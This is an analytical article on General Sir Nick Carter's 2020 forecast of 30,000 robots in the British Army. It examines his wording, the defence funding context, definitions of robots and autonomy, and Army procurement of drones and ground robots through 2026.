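# General Sir Nick Carter's 2020 forecast of 30,000 robots in the British Army

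## What Carter said and the defence review behind it

In November 2020 General Sir Nick Carter, then the head of the United Kingdom's armed forces, suggested in a television interview that the British Army of the 2030s might number 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots. Headlines described this as a quarter of the Army. Carter had hedged the remark heavily, and he made it during a dispute with the Treasury over funding. He had used the same figures before, in a version that gives a much better idea of what he may have had in mind.

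Carter spoke as Chief of the Defence Staff, a post that Forces News describes as professional head of the armed forces and principal military adviser to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary. He joined the Army in 1977, served in places including Northern Ireland, Bosnia, Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan, and ran the Army for four years before becoming Chief of the Defence Staff in June 2018. He left the post at the end of November 2021. He had a strong influence on plans for the Army's future but could not decide them, because ministers choose what they want the armed forces to do and how much to spend on them. He was not responsible for procurement either, as he told MPs more than once in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2021). His figure of 30,000 robots was a senior adviser's guess, made while the government was still deciding its plans.

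### The interview of 8 November 2020

Sky News broadcast the interview on the morning of Remembrance Sunday. TweakTown's *UK armed forces boss* quotes Carter's remarks on the subject at the greatest length. He said the country would see armed forces designed for the 2030s, and that they were moving in that direction but would not get there overnight. He declined to spell out what this meant, "not least because decisions haven't been taken", but said he was "hinting at" a different way of measuring military effect. "I suspect we can have an army of 120,000", he then said, "of which 30,000 might be robots, who knows".

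Carter hedged at the beginning, middle and end of the sentence. Some outlets shortened it. The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says* ended the quotation at "robots", which dropped the last hedge and made the remark sound more like a plan. Carter immediately went on to play down the importance of numbers, saying people should open their minds to the possibility that the effect an army can achieve, rather than its numbers, should drive decisions. According to the Guardian's report, the opening of which RallyPoint reproduces, he also stressed that he was not setting any particular target. Fox News (2020) reported him stressing that he spoke hypothetically and could not give accurate figures. Both are journalists' paraphrases, but they agree with each other and with his quoted words.

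Carter was much firmer about using robots than about the number, which he had qualified with "who knows". Taylor's *Sunday shows round-up* quotes him telling Sky's interviewer, Deborah Haynes, that the forces would "absolutely avail ourselves of autonomous platforms and robotics" wherever they could.

The same day, Carter appeared on the BBC's Andrew Marr Show. The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army* reports no figure from that conversation. Carter told Marr that nobody should doubt that warfare would look different in ten years and that there would be robots on the battlefield, as there already were. He said this might change the "manpower mix". He included reserves in this, because the pandemic had shown how useful they were, and expected "a very different mix" of people and machines. On whether the defence review then under way would recommend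 a smaller Army, he said no decisions had been made.

### Three versions of 120,000

Carter had already given the figure about eight months earlier, on a podcast in March 2020 (reported on the 19th). He divided an army of 120,000 into 30,000 robots, 40,000 regular soldiers, 30,000 to 40,000 reservists and 20,000 civilians. Those parts add up to 120,000 only with the lower number of reservists. The total also includes civilian staff, who make up a sixth of it and whom most counts of an army's strength leave out.

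In July Carter also used the figure of 120,000, but for a total that included no robots. Richard Drax, a Conservative MP and former soldier, asked him whether about 72,000 was the smallest Army he would accept. According to the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Carter replied that people measure military capability too much by counting platforms or human beings. He pointed out that the Army had a reserve of 30,000 and said he would far rather talk about "an Army of 120,000", meaning everyone who contributes to it.

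| Occasion | Total | Robots | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast, March 2020 | 120,000 to 130,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 regulars, 30,000 to 40,000 reservists, 20,000 civilians |
| Evidence to MPs, July 2020 | 120,000 | None in the total | Regulars and reservists together |
| Sky News, November 2020 | 120,000 | 30,000 | No breakdown |

The effect of these versions on soldiers depends on the size of the Army in 2020, and published figures vary because they count different people. A count for January 2020 gave 78,620 full-time personnel and 29,860 reservists, or 108,480 together. Most press reports that November gave the trained strength, 73,870, which excludes anyone who has not finished initial training. This was 8,180 below the target of 82,050, though some coverage put the shortfall at about 9,000. Drax's 72,000 was a rough figure for trained strength.

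The March breakdown is drastic compared with these. Forty thousand regulars would be little more than half of the Army's trained strength at the time, while the reserve would stay level or grow by about a third. Nearly all of the reduction would fall on full-time soldiers, and there would be almost as many robots as the 34,000 or so trained regulars who would go.

The November coverage gave a gentler picture. Fox News described Carter's future Army as some 90,000 human soldiers and 30,000 robots. Carter is not quoted as saying 90,000; the figure comes from subtracting the robots from the total, and its meaning depends on who is counted. If it covers only regulars, it exceeds even the target that the Army was failing to reach, so the robots would be added to an expanded force. If it covers regulars and reservists together, as Carter had meant in July, there would be about 18,000 fewer people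 than in January 2020, and a reserve of 30,000 would leave some 60,000 regulars. On the March breakdown, civilians would make up part of the 90,000 and there would be 40,000 regulars.

Carter did not repeat the March split in November, so it would be wrong to read it into what he told Sky. His evidence in July already did not fit easily with that split.

Kevan Jones, a Labour MP, asked Carter whether he would recommend cutting the Army to 50,000, and Carter said he would not. An Army with 40,000 regulars is smaller than that, unless the total includes the reserve. The podcast may have described a more distant future than the review did, or Carter may have been thinking aloud on both occasions.

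At the July hearing, Carter was also unsure what the machines would do. Looking 10 or 15 years ahead, he told Drax, "we do not yet know what automation will do for us", nor whether robots would have an impact. His one concrete example was a convoy of nine logistics trucks linked to one human driver, which was already possible. He thought technology might reduce the number of people needed in jobs away from the front line. But for the next 10 to 15 years he expected the ability to generate mass, meaning enough force to overwhelm an enemy on the battlefield, to remain very important. Drax asked what would happen if an enemy found a way to disable the technology after the soldiers had gone. Carter answered that any force built on new technology needs older methods to fall back on, much as a driver with satellite navigation should still be able to read a map. That is sensible, but it weakens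 the forecast, because an army needs more people if it keeps some ready to take over from its robots.

### The argument about money

The background to all of these remarks was the Integrated Review, the government's review of security, defence, development and foreign policy. The pandemic had interrupted it, and officials restarted it in June 2020. The armed forces had prepared by writing a description of how they expected to fight in the 2030s, which Carter summarised for MPs in July. Equipment would be smaller and faster, because hiding from the enemy would matter so much. Designers would probably give up some armour for mobility. Forces would use more long-range missiles and mix crewed, uncrewed and autonomous platforms on shared networks. Carter called this equipment "sunrise" capabilities, and the older equipment that would have to make way for it "sunset" capabilities.

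Carter wanted the defence review to run alongside a comprehensive spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. In the autumn the Chancellor, Rishi Sunak, dropped that plan because of the pandemic and announced a one-year spending review instead. Military chiefs had been expecting a three-year one, according to The Independent. Carter told the BBC that he understood the decision but that it was a "challenge", because the threat was modernising and Britain needed to modernise too.

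Carter told Sky that long-term investment gives the forces confidence to modernise, and that talks with Downing Street and the Treasury were continuing. Gizmodo's *UK Defense Chief Says Army Could Have 30,000 Robots by the 2030s* quotes him describing modernisation as a trade in which you "park some capabilities, perhaps from the industrial age", and look to those of an information age. It also reports that robot warfare was a major part of the Ministry of Defence's five-year budget proposal.

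Carter seems to have already believed in this picture of the future Army and to have used it when it was useful, rather than inventing the number as a lobbying line. He had given the same figure of 30,000 in March, months before Sunak abandoned the longer spending review. His successor as head of the Army, General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith, shared his interest in robots. A week before the Sky interview, according to The Defense Post, he had said that by 2025 he wanted to see people and machines routinely working together in teams.

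Carter asked for a budget settlement of three to five years, ideally five. He told MPs in July that the ministry had lived "hand to mouth" on annual settlements for three or four years. A department in that position has to find savings within the year, so it defers equipment programmes, which then miss their dates.

Mark Francois, a former armed forces minister on the committee, did not accept this. He cited the upgrade of Warrior, the Army's tracked infantry fighting vehicle. The upgrade had been running for more than a decade and was almost £250 million over budget, which he blamed on people being unable to take decisions. He said the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, had examined 32 major defence programmes and found that only five were due to arrive on time. Carter conceded that the Army had given two decades to Iraq and Afghanistan, where it needed different equipment,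 but he kept returning to funding. Both arguments have merit, but Francois's is the more serious problem for the 30,000 robot forecast, because a fixed budget does little good if the Army keeps changing its mind about what to buy.

### The settlement and what followed

Carter got his money before the end of November 2020, when the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, announced an extra £16.5 billion for defence over four years. Johnson also promised that there would be "no redundancies". Carter was more careful, saying in Forces News' *Military Chief* that the forces "might" still shrink through natural turnover, as people left and careers changed. The two statements are compatible because a government can reduce an army without sacking anyone by recruiting fewer people than leave.

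The government published the Integrated Review in March 2021 and, about a week later, a defence command paper setting out its military side. Carter welcomed the plans. In a speech that spring to the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, he said he could not remember a time when ends, ways and means had been more in balance, according to the text published by the UK government. The review set the ends, the November settlement provided the means, and the ways came largely from the "integrated operating concept", a short document on how the forces should compete with hostile states in peace as well as fight them in war. Carter sounded less enthusiastic after he left the post. In evidence published by UK Parliament, he called the command paper a policy framework, "in many ways quite aspirational", and said it was not designed to be a strategy.

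The new plans also made the Army smaller. Tobias Ellwood, who chaired the Defence Committee, put the reduction at 10,000 troops when Carter gave his farewell evidence on 9 November 2021. That would lower the old target of 82,050 to about 72,000. The Army had been well below its target, so the number of actual soldiers would fall by much less than 10,000. The cut moved the Army towards having fewer regulars but still left it very far from 40,000.

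Ellwood thought the cut was a mistake. He said drones and AI cannot stabilise a country or deliver humanitarian aid, and that the pandemic and the evacuation of Kabul that August had both shown the need for people. Carter replied that the country should invest properly in its reserve, which had supplied much of the resilience it needed during the pandemic. He did not cite machines to defend the cut. He had made the same point about the reserve to Andrew Marr a year earlier, and it fits the March breakdown, which had nearly as many reservists as regulars.

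Carter told the committee that the forces had "unashamedly" taken some risk by retiring equipment that did not fit their vision of the future, to free money for new equipment. He named the C-130 transport aircraft, the Puma helicopter, the Type 23 frigate and Warrior. Only Warrior belonged to the Army. Sixteen months earlier, Carter had told the same committee that Warrior would be "a critical capability" for close combat, when Francois pressed him about its upgrade. The change shows how quickly plans for land equipment could change, even while Carter was asking for consistency.

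After the long-term funding settlement, Carter assured MPs that the forthcoming equipment plan would be closer to balance than he or they could remember. Ellwood replied that, on the latest Budget figures, defence spending would fall by 0.4% over the next four years. Francois then raised the work of the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which gives major government projects traffic-light ratings and had assessed 36 defence programmes. He asked Carter how many were green, meaning on time and on cost. Carter guessed no more than half a dozen, but none were.

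Carter would not agree that the procurement system was broken, but he said its usual method was unlikely to keep up with technology. The ministry writes a detailed requirement, puts it out to competition and picks the best value for money, and by then, he said, the supplier has probably lost any incentive to innovate. When Drax asked him to rate the armed forces' readiness for the digital challenge out of ten, Carter answered, "Perhaps 3, gusting 4". Shared data and networks would let sensors, weapons and commanders work together, but he said the forces still kept much of their data in separate systems. He named two big problems for his successor. One was finding the right strategic culture and posture for an age of constant competition. The other was modernising "at the pace of relevance", which he said would depend on acquisition, experiment and choosing the right mix of equipment for the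 battlefield of the 2030s.

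## What would count as 30,000 robots

Carter did not tell Sky News what he meant by a robot, whether he was counting machines in service or machines bought, or when in the 2030s the Army would have them. Depending on the answers, 30,000 robots could be a few days' supply of cheap drones in a major war, or a fleet one and a half times the size of the armed forces' stock of vehicles and other land equipment.

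### Robots, automation and autonomy

In a January 2022 draft paper, *British Army Approach to Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, the British Army defined a robot as "a machine which provides mechanical assistance to a user", and added that robots have no inherent intelligence and are tools for specific tasks. Taken literally, that definition covers a winch or an ordinary truck. The paper's glossary is more useful because it treats "robotic" and "un-crewed" systems as the same thing, defining them as machines that carry out complicated actions independently of humans or together with them.

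An automated system follows fixed rules to respond to its sensors, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous system can "determine its own course of action by making its own decisions", usually with the help of AI. The Army warned that all these terms were provisional until the Ministry of Defence settled on official ones.

The Army's definition of a robot includes machines whose operators decide what they do. One example is the T4, a bomb-disposal robot. DE&S, the ministry's procurement organisation, ordered 50 T4s for £21 million, with the first due before the end of 2024. A T4 weighs just over 100 kg, climbs stairs and has an arm that its operator can use from a safe distance to unzip a bag or open a glove box. DE&S calls it both a "robot" and a "Remote Controlled Vehicle" in the same announcement.

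The Puma AE is a small surveillance drone that a soldier launches by hand and that flies for about two hours. Drone Wars UK's *Current UK military Drones* (2025) lists it as in service with the Army and the Royal Navy. With nobody aboard, it counts as a robotic system in the Army's glossary, but whether such a drone is autonomous depends on whose scale one uses. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) has five levels:

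1. Human operated.
2. Operator assistance, where the system helps the operator.
3. Task autonomy, where the system carries out pre-set tasks by itself once the operator starts them.
4. Conditional autonomy, where the operator selects an action and supervises the system as it carries it out in specified conditions.
5. Highly autonomous, where the system makes independent decisions within goals that humans define.

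A drone that flies itself between points chosen by its operator has "task autonomy" on this scale, but would be "automated" under the Army's glossary. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, noted in 2022 that people disagree about which term to use, and that a single machine may have several modes that need different amounts of human input.

Single-use attack drones matter most to the total, because an army can buy them in huge numbers. They fit the glossary's definition, and they do work that would otherwise need soldiers or artillery, which suits Carter's view that effect should count for more than numbers. But guided missiles also fit the definition, and nobody counts them in the size of an army. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, as quoted by Army Technology, grouped one-way drones with rockets, shells and missiles as "consumables" and put drones that survive repeated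 missions in a separate, reusable category. It seems right to exclude the consumables, at least from a figure that Carter added to a number of soldiers.

The label "autonomous" is little help in deciding whether these weapons count as robots. A UK government press release of June 2026, *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, includes first-person-view drones in its spending on "expendable autonomous systems". But a pilot normally flies these drones by watching the picture from their cameras.

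A supply vehicle that has nobody aboard and chooses its own route is the easiest machine to classify as a robot. The Army showed a self-driving vehicle called THESEUS on Salisbury Plain in March 2022, according to Army Recognition's *British army demonstrates cutting-edge robotic and autonomous systems* (2022). The same demonstration included a Terrier, an armoured engineering vehicle with remote and autonomous modes. A Terrier usually carries a crew, so whether it counted as a robot would depend on how it was being used. The linked convoy that Carter described to MPs is less advanced than THESEUS. Its trucks are automated rather than autonomous, because they copy the vehicle in front and somebody else has chosen the route.

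Carter probably meant to include machines under remote control. The Independent and Gizmodo both reported that his future force could have large numbers of "autonomous or remotely controlled machines". This evidence is weakened because the two reports may share a source (Gizmodo credited the Guardian) and neither attributes those words to him directly. But his own words also suggest this reading. If robots were already on the battlefield in 2020, Britain's best-known example was the Reaper, an armed drone that pilots fly from the ground. His phrase "autonomous platforms and robotics" also suggests that robotics includes more than autonomous machines.

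Counting only autonomous machines would also make the forecast depend on a term the government had not clearly defined. The *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* reproduces the committee's criticism that the UK had no operational definition of autonomous weapons systems. The committee thought this made it harder to form meaningful policy, and pointed out that a weapon can be autonomous in some critical functions but not others.

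### Machines held and machines bought

A count of robots can be a stock, which is how many the Army has on a given day, or a flow, which is how many it buys or uses up over a period. The difference matters far more for single-use drones than for tanks, which last for decades. The UK government says that Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month, and at that rate 30,000 would last about four and a half days.

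Counting the robots as a stock makes more sense than counting them as a flow, because Carter put them into the same total as people, and the people in an army are measured as a stock. Measuring people by the flow would be misleading. According to the Ministry of Defence (2020), 15,830 people joined the regular armed forces in 2019 and 15,230 left. Ten years at those rates would bring in 158,300 people, more than the 144,030 regulars then serving, but the forces would grow by only about 6,000. There is still a case for using the flow if drones are ammunition, since a country's ability to replace them would then matter more than the number in its warehouses.

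The official stock figures omit most of the relevant machines. The Ministry of Defence's *UK armed forces equipment and formations 2025* (2025) lists 180 uncrewed aircraft across all the services on 1 April 2025, three fewer than a year earlier. That total excludes mini drones, which the ministry's *Background Quality Report UK armed forces equipment and formations 2026* (2026) describes as simple aircraft below 25 kg that operate up to 2 km away. The Army could therefore buy thousands of small quadcopters without changing the published total. The 2025 commentary on land equipment gives no separate figure for uncrewed ground vehicles.

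Ministers have said more about deliveries. Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that the ministry had received over 1,500 uncrewed systems in the past year and had sent about 95,000 drones to Ukraine since July 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Unmanned Air Systems* (2025). Army Technology put the British forces' own deliveries since July 2024 at more than 7,900. These totals cover all the services and do not show how many machines have since crashed, worn out or gone into store.

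It is also sometimes unclear who a drone was bought for. Parallel Parliament's *Uncrewed Systems* (2026) records a question about what percentage of 5,400 drones bought in 2024 was for British forces. Al Carns, another defence minister, declined to answer on security grounds. An outsider can track purchases fairly well but will have to estimate how many drones British forces have.

### Thirty thousand or a quarter

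Carter forecast 30,000 robots, which headline writers turned into a quarter of the Army. The two figures match only if the Army has exactly 90,000 people, because robots make up a quarter of the combined total when there is one for every three people. If the Army had more or fewer people, the number of robots needed to reach a quarter would rise or fall with it.

| People counted | Number | Share that 30,000 robots would make | Robots needed for a quarter |
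|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by Carter's total of 120,000 | 90,000 | 25% | 30,000 |
| Regulars only, January 2020 | 78,620 | 28% | 26,207 |
| Regulars and reservists, January 2020 | 108,480 | 22% | 36,160 |
| Whole Army, January 2020 | 116,030 | 21% | 38,677 |

The last row adds the Gurkhas, who are soldiers recruited in Nepal, and smaller groups such as the Military Provost Guard Service.

The share reflects the mix of people and machines, which is what Carter was talking about. Its serious flaw is that the Army could move towards a quarter by losing soldiers, without buying any robots. The share also implies that one robot is equivalent to one soldier, when the robot might be a self-driving truck or a drone that fits in a rucksack. The number of robots has that second problem too, but it does not rise when recruitment goes badly. It is also the figure Carter gave, so it is the better test,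 with the share as useful extra information.

### By when

"The 2030s" runs from 2030 to 2039. If the Army started with no robots in January 2027, it would need to add 7,500 a year, on top of replacing losses, to have 30,000 by the end of 2030, or about 2,300 a year to have them by the end of 2039.

Carter's wording, as TweakTown quotes it, favours the later date, if anything, because an army can have a design for the 2030s well before it has the equipment. He did not attach a number of robots to the ten years he mentioned to the BBC. The fairest deadline for the forecast is the end of 2039.

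Even with a deadline, nobody can score the remark as a formal forecast, because Carter gave no probability. The Brier score, a common measure for yes-or-no forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the robots never arrive, a forecaster who gave them an 80% chance scores 0.64, and one who gave them 20% scores 0.04. Carter said "I suspect", which sounds like more than an even chance, and then "might" and "who knows", which sound like less, so he could claim to have been right whatever happens.

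Without a definition of "robot", two people could agree on every fact about the Army of 2039, including how many quadcopters it had, and still disagree about whether it had 30,000 robots.

### Three tests

We can avoid this problem by fixing the definitions now and judging the remark against each one. Every test below requires the British Army to have at least 30,000 machines at once, on at least one date up to the end of 2039. Drones that Britain buys for Ukraine and machines belonging to the Royal Navy or the RAF do not count.

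The loose test uses the most generous reading of "robots". It counts every uncrewed system the Army holds, including remotely controlled systems and single-use drones in storage. The Army could pass this test with one large order of cheap attack drones, then fail it after using them up in a week of fighting.

The middle test counts reusable machines held by units, whether or not a person steers them. The T4, the Puma and a self-driving supply vehicle all qualify, but single-use drones do not. This is probably closest to what Carter meant, because it counts robots that would be a lasting part of the force alongside the soldiers. Reaching 30,000 would take more machines than all the items in the main categories of the Ministry of Defence's 2025 list of land equipment, which range from armoured vehicles to Land Rovers and total about 19,600 for all the armed forces. The T4 contract works out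 at £420,000 a machine, including three years of maintenance and repair, and 30,000 machines at that price would cost £12.6 billion. An Army that passed this test would almost certainly have done so with small, cheap machines.

The strict test counts only reusable machines that work with substantial autonomy, meaning at least the fourth of the ministry's five levels, in ordinary service and not just in demonstrations. A supply vehicle that picks its own route under supervision passes, but the T4 does not, nor does a drone that only flies between points set by its operator. A machine can still pass if a person must approve every shot it fires. The British Army has ruled out autonomy "at the expense of meaningful human control", meaning that people must keep real judgement over the use of force, so its own policy would prevent it from meeting a test that required weapons free of human control.

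## What the British Army has planned, bought and fielded since 2021

None of the main plans for the British Army since 2021 sets a target number of robots, and the government does not publish how many the Army has. Contracts, answers to MPs and a few speeches give a partial picture. Soldiers seem to be getting thousands of small drones, while most ground robots are still being tested.

### Three stages to 2035

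The earliest of these plans is the January 2022 draft paper in which the British Army also defined a robot. By 2025, one light brigade would have its own robots, linked by a shared network. By 2030, the Army would have brigades that could fight while widely spread out, built around robots and a new generation of medium-weight vehicles. By 2035, every level of the division, a formation of several brigades, would use robots, and its junior commanders would have no experience of fighting without them.

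The 2025 brigade would keep its existing organisation and give its soldiers robots as extra tools. For the 2030 brigades, the Army would decide from the start which tasks to give to people and which to machines. A brigade designed that way might need fewer soldiers, which is the kind of change Carter meant by a different "manpower mix".

The paper gives no number of machines for any stage. The Army planned to judge progress by how much advantage the robots gave it on operations, which would not show how many it had. The paper's picture of 2035 does resemble Carter's, with fewer soldiers in the most dangerous places and more "small, cheaper and plentiful platforms".

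Without a number, there is no clear way to tell whether the Army met the 2025 stage. It appears to have done well on drones. The defence minister Al Carns said that 127 Army units were training with uncrewed aircraft as of March 2026, most of them with small ones (quoted in West, *Over 120 British Army units now training with drones*). That is far more units than one brigade contains, although a unit can train with drones without owning many.

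Ground robots seem to be behind schedule. According to the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), British soldiers were still testing ground vehicles on exercise in Estonia in May 2025. The manufacturer says the first ground robot joined the Army's targeting network in November 2026, on an exercise with two vehicles. Under the 2022 paper, a whole brigade was to be working with robots on a shared network by 2025, so the Army probably missed that part of the stage.

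### The 20-40-40 mix

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended a "20-40-40" mix for the Army: 20% crewed platforms, 40% reusable platforms and 40% consumables, including one-way attack drones.

The percentages are probably shares of fighting power rather than numbers of machines, although they look like a bigger commitment than Carter's quarter. UK Defence Journal's *British Army fields 10000 drones in six months* reports that General Sir Roly Walker, the head of the Army, has described the mix as three rings from which the Army will draw its lethality. The percentages can't be converted into a number of robots in any case, because the consumables include ordinary artillery shells.

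If the percentages did refer to numbers of platforms, the Army would need two reusable machines for each crewed one, so 30,000 reusable robots would require 15,000 crewed platforms. The main categories of land equipment for all the armed forces total only about 19,600 items.

The Defence Investment Plan keeps the three categories but drops the percentages. It refers to "survivable" crewed systems, growing numbers of "attritable" systems (cheap enough to risk losing) and "consumable" systems.

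Ministers have been equally vague about quantities. In September 2025 an MP asked Luke Pollard what progress he had made on ground vehicles for combat support. According to Parallel Parliament, Pollard began his answer by restating the review's recommendation to shift towards autonomy. UK Defence Journal's *UK to field swarm of AI drones within five years* reports that he has also confirmed that drones and ground vehicles will reach the forces in high numbers over five years. "High numbers" could mean hundreds of ground vehicles or tens of thousands of drones.

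### What the money is for

The Defence Investment Plan of June 2026 allocates £298 billion to defence over the four years to 2029/30. Over £5 billion of this, a little under 2%, is for autonomous systems. The ministry calls it its largest ever investment in drones. The Army gets less than half of the money for autonomous systems, because about £2.9 billion goes to naval projects, including uncrewed warships and mine-hunting equipment.

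The Army's part includes £1.6 billion of new investment in drones and the ASGARD targeting network. The five programmes below total £1.45 billion, so they probably account for most of it.

| Programme | Money to 2029/30 | Machines promised |
|---|---|---|
| Land Lethality Pipeline: cheap expendable systems and weapons, shared with commandos and special forces | £400 million | No number |
| ASGARD: software and networks linking sensors to weapons | £370 million | No number |
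| CORVUS: long-range surveillance | £310 million (new money) | Up to 24 drones by 2029 |
| NYX: armed drones to fly with Apache attack helicopters | £220 million | Up to 24 drones by 2030 |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150 million | No number |

The only quantities given are for large drones, and they total 48 at most. The biggest programme will mainly buy machines and weapons that the Army expects to lose. It could help the Army pass the loose test, but would help much less with the middle test, which counts only reusable machines. The Army also shares a further £210 million for one-way attack drones with the Navy and the RAF, and this spending would also help much less with the middle test.

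The £150 million for ground vehicles has to cover the development and production of heavy vehicles that can carry a range of loads and medium ones that directly support soldiers in close combat. If the Army spent all of it on machines at the price of the T4 bomb-disposal robot, about £420,000 each, it would get around 360. To get 30,000, it would have to pay £5,000 each. Over the same four years, the Army will spend £4.4 billion, nearly thirty times as much, on the crewed armoured vehicles Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3.

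One fairly clear case of drones taking over from crewed aircraft is the Wildcat reconnaissance helicopter, which the Army will start retiring early, from 2027. The ministry says CORVUS and NYX, along with new helicopters, will help make up for the loss.

The plan is much less specific about the 2030s, the decade of Carter's forecast. The ministry intends to invest at least £36 billion in land equipment between 2030 and 2035, and expects uncrewed systems to become "ubiquitous" around a core of crewed vehicles. It has left spending in those years unallocated because it expects to buy technology that nobody has invented yet. Waiting seems wise given how fast drones are changing, but it means the Army has no funded programme for anything like 30,000 reusable robots. The ministry must report to Parliament on progress every year, starting by July 2027.

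*UK plans to invest in UGVs in context of Ukraine experience* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported that Dan Jarvis, then Defence Secretary, announced the money for ground vehicles in a speech on 23 June 2026. The government that took office that summer appears to have kept the plan. A written answer of 17 July, published by UK Parliament (2026), repeated the figure of £5 billion and mentioned ground vehicles. Jarvis's successor, Wes Streeting, backed the order for the new CORVUS surveillance drones in the Ministry of Defence's *Fleet of spy drones to equip British soldiers and back jobs*. The order is better evidence than the written answer because a contract is harder to abandon than a statement, but it covers only those drones.

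### Drones ordered and delivered

The most detailed official figures are in the Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026), published on 16 September. Under a £16 million deal, three British companies were supplying 1,025 small drones, and deliveries were nearly complete:

- 670 Skydio X10s, which can be in the air in under a minute and fly at up to 45mph;
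- 245 FOXE-NATO drones, which weigh less than 250g and have infrared cameras for use at night;
- 110 SONORA drones, which soldiers use for training before they fly similar machines on operations.

These work out at about £15,600 each. At that price 30,000 would cost roughly £470 million, less than a tenth of the money for autonomous systems. The Army would also have to pay for operators, repairs and replacements, but it could plausibly afford 30,000 reusable robots if nearly all of them were small drones.

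On the same day, the ministry announced a contract worth up to £400 million with Tekever for the AR5, a long-endurance surveillance drone that can carry 50kg of cameras and sensors. The first order is for six, and the total could reach 24 by 2029. The AR5 will replace Watchkeeper. The Army's suppliers built 54 Watchkeepers under a £1 billion contract, according to Drone Wars UK's *Large Aerial Systems*. Seven of them crashed in the UK during tests or training. The Army will have fewer large drones, but it may well get more use out of them if they are more reliable.

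Watchkeeper is also an example of slow procurement. It was due in service in 2011, and a few reached Afghanistan only in the last weeks of British operations there in late 2014. The Army's RAPSTONE programme, which includes the deal for small drones, now aims to get new equipment from industry to the front line within 24 months. Army Technology describes a faster track for uncrewed systems, with a delivery time of three months. These changes are meant to address the problem Carter described to MPs.

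There is no official total for the Army's drones. Drone Wars UK's *A summary of current UK military drones* (2025) covers twenty known types, including the tiny Black Hornet and Bug reconnaissance drones that the Army uses, but sorts them by service and status rather than quantity. According to Parallel Parliament, Carns told an MP in March 2026 that the ministry "does not routinely publish procurement quantities for uncrewed systems", citing commercial and operational sensitivity. The ministry seems willing to publish numbers when the news is good, since it gave exact quantities for the September order, including the training drones.

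Purchases appear to have started from a low base. Spending on drones, excluding those for Ukraine, had earlier been given as over £450 million. In April 2026 Pollard said that more than £300 million of this had gone on research and development, according to Parallel Parliament. That left roughly £150 million for everything else across all three services.

Figures for orders and deliveries can also seem to conflict. In a Commons exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Drone Procurement*, the shadow Defence Secretary cited a government written answer when he said that the government had ordered only three drones for British forces in its first financial year. Yet Pollard reported that more than 1,500 uncrewed systems were delivered in the year to December 2025. Both could be true if most of the deliveries came from older contracts or from orders placed after that first year, or if the two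 figures cover different kinds of machine.

The headline of UK Defence Journal's report on Walker's speech gives by far the largest figure for the Army, 10,000 drones in six months. The September deal would account for about a tenth of that. Walker said the Army had concentrated that year on the "attritable" 40% of its mix. He said the money had been spent, the equipment had been delivered, and thousands of autonomous systems were reaching units alongside the drones.

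The 10,000 drones were fielded over six months, and that total doesn't show how many the Army will still have a year later. Small drones crash and wear out, and some of these may be single-use. If all of them were reusable and still working, the Army would already be a third of the way to 30,000 on the middle test. It would also be adding drones at a rate equivalent to 20,000 a year, more than the 2,300 to 7,500 a year it needs, depending on the deadline.

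### Ground robots and the ASGARD network

ASGARD uses software, including AI, to connect the drones, satellites and soldiers that find targets with the weapons that can hit them. If a drone spotted an enemy vehicle, for example, the network would help a commander choose between artillery, a missile and a single-use drone. It is meant to shorten the time between finding a target and striking it. British troops in Estonia already use ASGARD. The government spent about £100 million on it over two years, and is spending another £70 million in 2026/27.

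In November 2026 the Army took two GEREON tracked ground robots from ARX Robotics to Kenya for Exercise Haraka Storm, where they worked with soldiers of 4 Brigade. *ARX robot first to plug into British Army's ASGARD network* (West, 2026) reports that, according to the company, GEREON was the first ground robot to identify targets and send them into the ASGARD network. Soldiers also left a GEREON to watch a supply route.

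West's report is unclear on whether one or both robots sent targets to the network. Szondy (2026), in *AI battlefield robots make British Army's targeting cycle 10x faster*, writes that both were linked to it and acted as forward scouts.

The tenfold gain in speed is ARX's own figure. It covers the whole process of finding a target, deciding what to do and acting, and it depends heavily on how slow that process was without the robots. An exercise with two vehicles also cannot show how well dozens would work together, or how they would cope with an enemy jamming their communications. ARX says that at an earlier exercise in Estonia the system could work up to 20km ahead of troops, a distance at which communications would matter a great deal.

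4 Brigade is due to deploy to NATO's eastern flank in April 2027. If it takes GEREONs along, they will be much closer to ordinary service than they were in Kenya.

The British Army has bought GEREON robots with surveillance equipment from ARX through RAPSTONE. After winning this contract, its first with the Army, ARX began manufacturing in the UK in April 2026. West puts the factory's capacity at up to 1,800 vehicles a year. Even if the factory ran at full capacity from January 2027 to the end of 2039 and the Army bought every vehicle, it would get 23,400, fewer than the 30,000 Carter forecast.

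There is no official total for ground robots either. The firmest number is the order for 50 T4s. With the 1,025 small drones and the first six AR5s, these itemised orders total 1,081 machines, about 95% of them small drones.

### The number of soldiers

On 1 July 2026 the Army had 70,950 full-time soldiers who had finished training for their trade, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Quarterly service personnel statistics* (2026). This is the official measure closest to the trained strength of 73,870 that the press quoted in 2020. The number of trained soldiers had risen slightly over the year, the first annual increase since late 2021. A broader measure, which also counts soldiers still learning a trade after basic training, was 75,200.

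| | January 2020 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulars, including those in training | 78,620 | 73,660 | −4,960 |
| Volunteer reservists | 29,860 | 25,780 | −4,080 |
| Whole Army, including Gurkhas and smaller groups | 116,030 | 108,780 | −7,250 |

Carter had argued for investing more in the reserve, but it has shrunk proportionally about twice as much as the regular force.

The government now plans to increase the number of regulars to 76,000 between 2030 and 2035. Carter's March 2020 breakdown had 40,000, which would have meant losing nearly half of the Army's full-time soldiers as the robots arrived. Under current plans, the Army would add its robots to a slightly larger regular force.

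## The reactions, tested against later events

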